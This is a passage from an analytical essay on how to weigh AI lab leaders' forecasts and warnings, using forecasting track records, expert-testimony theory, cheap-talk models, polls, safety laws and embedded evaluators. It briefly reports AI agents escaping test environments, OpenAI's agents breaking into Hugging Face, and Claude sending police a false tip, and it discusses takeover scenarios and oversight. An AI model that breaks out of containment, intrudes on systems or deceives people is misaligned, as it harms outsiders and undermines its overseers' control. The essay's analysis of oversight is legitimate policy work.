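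Amodei predicted a risk that AI would be able to help with such an attack, not that one would happen, so the lack of any known attack doesn't count against him. By 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models gave meaningful help with such weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. That partly supports his prediction, but "can't rule out" is a much weaker claim than "all the missing pieces", and Amodei's own company made the judgement. The best test would be a trial in which outsiders gave some novices a model without safeguards and others only the internet, then compared how far they got with harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps.

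Warnings of harm also differ from other forecasts in that people act on them. If an engineer predicts a flood, the town raises its sea wall and the water stays out, she may still have been right. This reasoning can excuse any failed warning, including OpenAI's fear that people would misuse GPT-2. The engineer can avoid the problem by also predicting how high the water will rise, which the wall doesn't change. Likewise, a lab leader could predict how well a model will do in a particular trial by a particular date.

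Amodei's forecast about entry-level work is hard to judge because it runs until 2030 and he said only what AI "could" do. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* treats 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI as early support for him. Employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts that year, so the cuts attributed to AI were less than 5% of the total, and executives may prefer to blame AI when they have hired too many people. But layoffs are a poor measure of what happens to beginners, because a company can cut entry-level jobs just by not advertising them.

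In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei gave a much shorter deadline, saying AI might do most of software engineers' work within 6 to 12 months. Other chief executives on the panel objected that this was unrealistic. Even if he is right about the work, that alone won't determine what happens to engineers' jobs, as the outcome of Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed.

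### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

We can't tell whether the leaders' errors are large without knowing how everyone else did. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the most direct comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared his own forecasts and those of other groups with what happened. His own came from an article he wrote in March 2025 and from formal predictions he had made since August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters.

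Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political and world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders expected faster progress than occurred, and their overestimates were small.

| Question | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd said 32%, which was higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
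| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd said 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most said 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
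| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in late 2024 was about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd is open about his own mistakes. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Two of his formal forecasts fell outside the range he had given, both because progress was much faster than he expected. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

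Todd isn't a neutral judge, however. His March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the chief executives' hype. A finding that almost everybody was too cautious makes that article look better. The numbers are easy to check, but the period also favoured optimists because progress sped up in 2024. Todd says many of his errors came from expecting it to slow down again. One wrong assumption like this can make a dozen forecasts wrong, so the rows of the table aren't independent evidence.

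Todd's conclusion also applies mainly to technology and revenue. Most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and he thinks they were right.

According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". Amodei's forecast about code just fits this rule of thumb, if it was about Anthropic. The rule could be applied to longer forecasts in two ways. Something leaders expect in five years should arrive within six if they are typically up to a year late, but it could take fifteen if things typically take up to three times as long as they predict.

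### Other forecasters' records

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, has more systematic evidence. Between June and October 2022, it asked 169 people to forecast long-term threats to humanity and many shorter-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

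Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. Nobody yet knows whether such errors are a good guide to the accuracy of longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the questions about 2030 must resolve before the institute can compare short-range accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years.

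The institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This brought their forecasts closer to the lab leaders' views, as we would expect if the leaders had been closer to the truth, though the forecasters could also have been overreacting to a year of strong AI progress.

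The panel's forecast about mathematics shows a weakness of the Brier score, which depends on whether an event happens by the deadline but not on how early. In 2025 the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI did so in 2026, so the forecast scores a respectable 0.16, even though most of those experts would have been astonished to hear that it would take only a year.

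Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of expected benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were further off on a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. They were predicting only about a year ahead and had recently seen one new model raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so up-to-date evidence may have helped them more than any special skill.

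Kokotajlo and Lifland erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario they wrote with several others, described faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, and the estimate of 70% to 90% that Todd cites also comes from their organisation. They underestimated earnings. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

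Older surveys of researchers are harder to interpret. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander's 2023 essay in Asterisk, *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged their predictions "just right" on the whole. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be true, since forecasters can be accurate on average across many milestones and still misjudge the few that turn out to matter most.

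The critics' record is just as mixed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But Marcus also made a correct forecast for 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In early 2026 The Argument, an online magazine, complained that many writers reason "I hate AI, therefore it is not going to be economically impactful". That is the opposite of the bias critics accuse the labs of, and it has led some critics to underestimate AI as badly as Musk overestimated it.

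### Which leaders have a record to judge

None of the forecasts by Hassabis and Legg in the table has been settled yet. Legg's is the most impressive in form, because he gave dates with probabilities in 2011 and still held to 2028 in 2023, when many others had moved their dates by decades. If human-level AI arrives by 2028, he will deserve a lot of credit, but it would still be a single forecast that he gave no better than even odds.

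Musk has two clear misses, both on essentially the same question. A forecaster who is right half the time would miss two in a row a quarter of the time, so the two misses alone are weak evidence that he forecasts badly. A better reason to doubt his dates is that he moved the deadline without explaining his error. Altman has predicted AI's capabilities well and how fast people would adopt it less well, though he hedged both kinds of forecast heavily. Zuckerberg's one clear success was a forecast about a product he could offer to billions of people himself.

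Amodei has made more checkable forecasts than any other lab leader, which counts in his favour even where he was wrong. His wrong forecasts so far have been too early, and the errors are larger for the wider economy than for what AI can do inside Anthropic. He and his company have also become more definite over time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that five months later, Anthropic cited that essay when it told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

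Anthropic defined "powerful AI" as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but reaching it in most disciplines is far harder. A Redwood writer had to devise a more precise version of the forecast and doubted it would come true. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic described a drastic acceleration of progress as imminent, this time without giving a date.

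Three of Amodei's forecasts reach their deadlines in 2027. In January we should know whether AI does most of what software engineers do, and a few months later whether Anthropic's "powerful AI" has arrived. By September we may be able to judge whether AI agents could take over the internet, if there is an agreed way to test that safely by then.

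## How records and motives should change what we believe

Congress may vote on an AI law before Amodei's forecasts reach their deadlines, and few of its members could test a frontier model for themselves. They are in the position of jurors who hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell down. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that people in this position can use:

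- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other side
- how many other experts agree
- what other experts think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

### Arguments and credentials

Goldman separates statements that outsiders can check from those that only experts can. Lab leaders make both kinds, such as general arguments about AI and claims about unreleased models. Goldman says that even when an argument depends on inside knowledge, a layperson can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points but gets no answers back.

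By that standard, Amodei did fairly well in his exchange with Nathan Calvin, because he responded to most of the complaints and conceded three. He did badly in his interview with Anderson Cooper if, as Soares says, he changed the subject. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too, and this warning applies to chief executives, who get plenty of coaching.

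Qualifications are weaker evidence of good judgment about AI than about medicine. Hinton's Turing Award shows that computer scientists admire his work on deep learning, but there is no comparable award for correctly predicting how AI will affect humanity. An assessment of a particular claim, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, is far more informative than a general opinion about the company's researchers.

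Some philosophers think Goldman was too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably reach better-justified opinions by assessing the experts. That worry is most serious for debates, where a layperson may not recognise a good answer. It is less serious for interests, which Goldman notes are often among the most accessible facts about an expert.

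### What a biased adviser can tell us

An interest can distort what people say even when they aren't lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But readers should still be less impressed by a favourable result if a drug company paid for the study.

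The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased adviser can convey. In their model, the adviser knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The adviser's words are "cheap talk", meaning that he faces no direct penalty for lying. If the two want different things, the adviser can't credibly report exactly what he knows. He can only indicate a range that the truth lies in, and the ranges are generally wider the further apart their aims are.

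Suppose a ski village asks Ola, who sells avalanche barriers, to rate its avalanche danger from 0 to 100. The villagers start out thinking every level is equally likely, and they want barriers that match the danger. Ola wants the barriers to be 10 points stronger than that. If the villagers believed his exact figures, he would report a danger of 50 as 60. They would learn to subtract 10, he would start adding 20, and soon they could learn nothing from his figures.

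Ola can still tell the villagers truthfully whether the danger is above or below 30. If he says "below", they build for the middle of that range, which is 15. If he says "above", they build for 65. When the real danger is 20, Ola would like barriers for 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is, so he has no reason to exaggerate. When it is 40, he would like barriers for 50, and 65 is closer. Telling the truth suits him at every level of danger, as long as he minds barriers that are too strong as much as ones that are too weak. But the villagers learn only which of the two ranges the danger is in. He could credibly distinguish three ranges if he wanted barriers 5 points too strong, but he could tell them nothing credible about the level of danger if he wanted barriers 25 points too strong.

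According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while talk between people with directly opposed interests is worthless. Lab leaders and the public are between these extremes, since an AI catastrophe would hurt both but only the leaders profit from AI companies.

If lab leaders resemble Ola, we should take the broad message of their warnings more seriously than the details. "AI could soon be very dangerous" may be credible from Amodei even if "6 to 12 months" conveys little more than "soon". But the model leaves out a lot, including that Amodei has a reputation to protect and rivals who can contradict him, while Ola speaks only once.

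*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theoretical models in which people can withhold information but can't fake it. A lab's score on a public benchmark is close to the second case, because others can repeat the test once the AI model is on sale. A remark about what the lab's next model can do is much closer to cheap talk.

### How far a warning should move us

The chatbot example used likelihood ratios to infer a motive from an act. We can use the same method to infer whether a claim is true from the fact that someone makes it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a speaker who gains from alarm warns about it. There is a 90% chance he would give the warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it weren't.

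Of 1,000 possible dangers like this one, 100 would be real, and he would warn about 90 of them. He would also warn about 540 of the 900 that weren't real. Only 90 of his 630 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to only 14%. A warning from a speaker with no stake, who warns about 80% of real dangers and 20% of false ones, should raise it from 10% to 31%. She misses more real dangers than he does, but her warnings are stronger evidence because she gives far fewer false ones.

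The table adds a speaker who loses out when people are alarmed, such as a manufacturer warning customers about its own product. It also shows what to believe when each speaker says there is nothing to worry about.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
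| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Loses from alarm | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |

Someone who loses from alarm rarely warns, so when he does, he has most likely seen evidence of danger. This is why statements against interest count for more. His reassurances are weak evidence, because he would probably have given them anyway. If a speaker gains from alarm, his warnings should barely change our beliefs, but with these numbers his reassurances should count as much as those of somebody with no stake.

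It is therefore a mistake to discount everything a company says by the same amount. People who dismiss Altman's warnings as hype, for example, ought to find his calmer remarks quite convincing. If he gains from alarm, his statement in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct went against his interest. Most critics don't reason this way, and they may be right not to, because a lab's interests depend on its audience. It may want investors to think its models are extraordinarily powerful and regulators to think it has them under control.

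We therefore have to consider who each statement was meant for and what the company stood to gain from it. Hubinger was speaking against Anthropic's interest when he admitted that it had no plan yet, whereas Anthropic's conclusion that its own models posed a low risk of catastrophe served its interest. Even readers who trust Anthropic because it warns about AI so often should discount that conclusion heavily.

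General warnings about AI are harder to place in the table. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, reported that some executives say their warnings reflect genuine concern. He added that candid chief executives could make up for weak regulation without slowing their companies' growth. If so, candour is good for business, but Axios noted that it could backfire if frightened voters demanded regulation. Because lab leaders have business reasons both to warn and not to warn, their general warnings probably belong between the table's first two rows.

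An admission can also hurt a company less than it seems to. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself, so staying silent might have hurt OpenAI more. A company may also admit small failures to make its larger claims more believable.

### Agreement that adds nothing

When many experts repeat a warning, their agreement adds no evidence if they all believe it only because one person does. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are right exactly when he is, so a thousand followers tell us no more than the guru alone.

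The likelihood ratio shows exactly when a second opinion helps. Say that Amodei warns of a danger and Altman agrees with him:

Combined ratio = (Amodei's likelihood ratio) × (chance Altman agrees if the danger is real ÷ chance he agrees if it isn't)

If Altman is equally likely to agree with Amodei whether or not the danger is real, the last fraction is one and his agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if he agrees only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

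A second warning should change beliefs more when it is independent of the first. The listener who started at 10% should be at 14% after hearing a warning from the speaker who gains from alarm. She should stay at 14% if a colleague merely repeats it, but go up to 40% if the speaker with no stake investigates separately and also warns.

The endorsements Amodei received within nine hours on 12 September look more like repetition. Nobody can investigate much in nine hours, and a slowdown for everyone might have suited Altman, Hassabis and Musk even if the danger were imaginary. But all three run labs with strong models, so they may already have seen the same warning signs. Their endorsements would be stronger evidence if they had described those signs.

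Alexander relies on researchers with no company affiliation, who make better witnesses. Researchers' answers in 2016 suggest that they aren't simply following the labs. But Goldman points out that people in the same field often take their ideas from the same few experts, even if they never influence one another. If researchers read the same books about superintelligence, they don't count as 1,580 independent witnesses. Their agreement is informative only if they could have disagreed. LeCun knows the arguments well and rejects them, which is some evidence that researchers in the field aren't a guru's followers.

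### What a record of predictions is worth

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. In his example, hardly anybody in 2000 could say whether the sun would be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore confirm an astronomer's expertise without learning any astronomy. The best tests are questions with many possible answers, because they are hard to get right by luck.

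Lab leaders' forecasts have mostly been about what AI can do and how well it sells, and skill at predicting capability may not carry over to predicting harm. An engineer may accurately predict the top speed of next year's cars without knowing how many people will die on the roads, which depends on speed limits, seat belts and drunk driving. Predicting AI capability takes knowledge of chips, data and training methods, but predicting harm also requires knowing what criminals want, how fast companies fix their software, and whether an AI system that could do something terrible would do it.

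One way to handle this is to judge a warning's claim about what AI will be able to do separately from its claim about what AI will do. Suppose a lab leader says there is an 80% chance that AI agents will be able to take over the internet by some date, and a 50% chance that they will do it if they can, which implies a 40% chance of a takeover. A listener might start from his 80%, since capability is what he knows best, but lower it to 50% because his dates tend to run early. His record on capability gives her no reason to accept his second figure, so she uses her own, say 10%, and gets a 5% chance of a takeover.

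The second figure is so hard to estimate because nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the people who warn of one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the warnings are right, and that if they are, each year brings a 10% chance of disaster. After one quiet year, our estimate that the warnings are right should fall to 9%, and after five it should still be 6%. If the warnings were only about AI that nobody has built yet, quiet years shouldn't lower our estimate at all. Nor can anyone build up a good record of predicting extinction, because no one would be left to score a correct forecast.

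Smaller events that would come before a catastrophe are better tests. An AI takeover would presumably require agents that get out of their test environments, break into other people's computers and avoid detection. In 2026 agents did the first two at least once, which should make the takeover scenario more credible than it was in 2023. But they got caught, and nobody has shown that they were trying to gain power. Someone who doubted in 2023 that agents would ever do such things should revise that opinion, but may still doubt the rest of the scenario.

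Forecast dates that tend to be too early need a different correction. Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply the wait company leaders promise by up to three. Amodei's forecast about the internet, for March to September 2027, would then extend to September 2029. The rule is based on a modest number of forecasts, nearly all about capability or business, so it is only a rough guide.

We can move a forecast's date back without lowering the probability that it eventually comes true. An event that arrives two years later than forecast can still matter enormously, and a government that needs three years to prepare would not be ready by either date. For most outside forecasters, we should move the date earlier instead.

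A wrong sales forecast, on its own, is little evidence of dishonesty, because honest managers often get sales wrong. When OpenAI's staff privately guessed how many people would use ChatGPT, they had no audience to impress, and most of their guesses were still far too low. To show that a forecast was dishonest, we would need evidence that the forecaster believed something else, such as an internal email with a different figure. A long run of errors that all helped the company raise money would also be suspicious, though wishful thinking could produce the same pattern.

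But such mistakes do weaken a company's claim to foresee how its technology will affect the world. How many jobs AI replaces, or how many people become dependent on chatbots, depends on who uses the product, for what and how soon. OpenAI's staff misjudged these things in 2022, and Altman has since admitted that he was too optimistic about how fast people change their habits. These errors are a reason to doubt confident promises about curing diseases as much as confident warnings about unemployment.

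### The critics have interests too

When Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" in April 2026, just after Anthropic had announced Mythos, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). As Amodei's main competitor, Altman had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, so his accusation is very weak evidence. He may know a lot about how AI companies market themselves, but his own company has warned of catastrophe too, and he didn't explain how to tell a sincere warning from marketing.

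Other critics also have something to gain:

- **Rivals and suppliers.** LeCun now runs an AI company. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to most of the industry, has said that low trust in AI is helping China to win in innovation.
- **Investors.** Andreessen's firm and Sacks have put money into start-ups that strict laws might hurt. People who own Anthropic shares have the opposite interest in praising the company's caution.
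- **Officials.** A government that accepted the warnings would have to do something about them, perhaps at the expense of economic growth. Some agencies, on the other hand, would gain staff and powers.
- **Campaigners.** Nonprofits that warn about AI need donors, and accusing a famous company brings publicity. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell that dismisses the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares have one that proclaims it.

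The table's logic applies to all of them. Ted Cruz's remark about guardrails went against his usual position, so it is stronger evidence than the same words from a campaigner for regulation. CA23's admission that Anthropic had probably improved its rivals' safety practices is more persuasive because it comes in a mostly critical essay. The thousand signatures on *The MisAnthropic Statement* should count as a thousand separate judgements only if the signatories looked into Anthropic independently, which most probably didn't.

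Some critics have forecasting records too. A reader who expects Amodei's predictions to come true later than he says, because his dates are usually too early, should treat Gary Marcus's doubts about AI and mathematics with similar caution. But most critics of the labs' motives have never made a forecast that anyone could score. Sacks could say which laws Anthropic would support next year, and which it would oppose, if it were seeking regulatory capture. We could then find out whether he understands the company.

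A critic's interests matter only when we have to take the critic's word for something, such as what Amodei privately believes. Anyone can look up the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy, so it makes no difference if a competitor is the one who points them out.

### Whom Americans trust

Most Americans already discount what the labs' leaders say. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not much or none. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports a Pew survey from November in which 33% had confidence in leaders of the technology industry as a whole, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

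Only one of these surveys asked about sincerity. In May, the polling firm Morning Consult gave 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Just 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, and 12% agreed that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. But many people have no firm view. Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, and when Morning Consult asked about Anthropic by name, 73% didn't know or had no opinion.

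A third of the people in that survey thought AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Critics who say the labs exaggerate the danger are making a different complaint, although Morning Consult didn't ask whether the companies exaggerate.

Warning people about AI hasn't made Amodei especially popular. In an August poll for CNBC of Americans aged 18 to 34, 24% trusted him to act responsibly on AI (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had said he wasn't worried about human-level AI, was trusted most, at 35%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that around 70% distrusted each of Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman. Fame could explain much of the gap between Nadella and Amodei, because Microsoft was well known long before most people had heard of Anthropic.

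Distrust also varies by country. Laughlin subtracted the share of people who distrust ChatGPT from the share who trust it, and got 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. These figures measure trust in a product, which may differ from trust in the executives who sell it.

The Quinnipiac poll also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, almost the same share as distrusted the leaders of AI companies. So many people must share the leaders' stated fear without trusting them. These views are consistent, since people may have heard the warning from someone else, or may be afraid partly because of who is in charge. But the level of fear depends heavily on the question. In Morning Consult's survey, only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation. Agreeing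 with that is a stronger position than being somewhat concerned, and the survey took place four months before Coxon's resignation.

Distrust of the leaders seems to have made people want outside checks more than a complete halt. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 9% opposed this.

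## Rules that let outsiders check safety claims

Even if nobody can determine lab leaders' motives, lawmakers can write rules that make a cynical leader act much like a sincere one. A shopper doesn't need to know whether a butcher is honest if an inspector tests the scales every few months. Similarly, the 86% of Americans who want AI companies to meet independent safety standards don't have to agree on whether Amodei or Altman is sincere.

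Rules can make safety claims more credible by penalizing lies. A lab that exaggerates its precautions often risks little more than embarrassment, so much of what it says gives outsiders little reason to believe it. A penalty's deterrent effect depends roughly on its size multiplied by the chance of detection. Neither a huge fine for undetectable lies nor a thorough inspection backed by a trivial fine will deter much.

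Several laws already apply to what labs say about safety.

| Law | What it compels | Who checks | Penalty | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general and its emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation | Trade secrets and security details |
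| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, and more for repeat violations | Much the same |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers since August 2026) | Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and answer the European Commission's questions | The Commission, which can test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales | From the public, much of what companies tell the Commission |
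| US securities law | Companies must not mislead investors about anything important to them | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who sue | Damages and fines, or prison for deliberate fraud | Dangers that a reasonable investor wouldn't care about |
| Consumer protection law | Companies must not deceive customers | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Court orders, refunds and sometimes fines | Anything a company makes no claims about |
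| Whistleblower protection | Companies must not punish staff who report dangers to the authorities | Courts, if an employee sues | Court orders, and often compensation and legal costs | Whatever staff don't notice or don't dare report |

### California, New York and Brussels

SB 53 lets each lab write its own safety framework but requires the lab to follow it. It also bans false statements, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. A forecast of catastrophe that turns out wrong therefore isn't an offence, though claiming to have run a safety test that never took place would be.

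A lab can avoid much of this by promising little in the document that the law covers. Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a weaker set of rules, called a "frontier compliance framework", alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin said that Anthropic was the first company to write such a framework and that the framework had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. The ban on false statements also covers what Anthropic says elsewhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a company that revises a promise hasn't necessarily made a false statement.

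California also defines a serious incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

The fines are small too. Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes in September 2026. The European fine is much larger, since 3% of $65 billion in turnover would be almost $2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, and it can demand access to a model instead of relying on the company's own tests.

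However, the EU's law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that stage. The scope of the exemption is debatable, because the law also requires makers of the most powerful models to address risks that stem from development.

### What investors, customers and employees can enforce

Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a prospectus contains an important falsehood or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares and lost money can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company is much less likely to lose a lawsuit for warning too much, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that its leaders expect a disaster.

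Securities law is better at exposing facts that a company already knows. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of people's data as something that could happen when it already had. A lab would take a similar legal risk if it told investors that its agents "could" escape a test environment after its logs had recorded an escape.

The law even covers sincerity to some extent. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in a listing document can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion. Suppose a lab told investors, "We believe the risk from our models is low," while its leaders wrote to each other that it was high. Investors who sued could demand those messages, much as Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal. Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can get private evidence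 of what executives believe.

However, investors can recover only their own losses, and most people an AI catastrophe would hurt own no shares. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so it publishes no prospectus, although defrauding private investors would still be illegal.

Consumer law can make a voluntary promise binding. After the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The same approach could work if a lab said its chatbot was safe for teenagers when its tests showed otherwise. It is unlikely to work for claims about extinction, because a claim has to matter to customers to count as deceptive, and few people choose a chatbot based on extinction risk.

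Employees are often the first to know when a company's public account is wrong. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, so a Californian lab could no longer block such reports with an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only if they raise their concerns with certain people, such as the attorney general or a manager. Coxon worked on pretraining and published his warning on X, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected him. Another California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

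### Evaluators inside the labs

Most of these laws rely on documents that labs write about themselves. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need to be inside the company. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

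Amodei pledged in September that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic let in METR's team in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out detailed terms for two of them.

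| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
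| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, in two reports | Yes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Telling readers about redactions | Allowed, including whether findings depended on the missing material | Allowed, including how redactions affected the conclusions | Allowed if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
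| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law requires it to continue | It ends unless OpenAI agrees to more | The same, though both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

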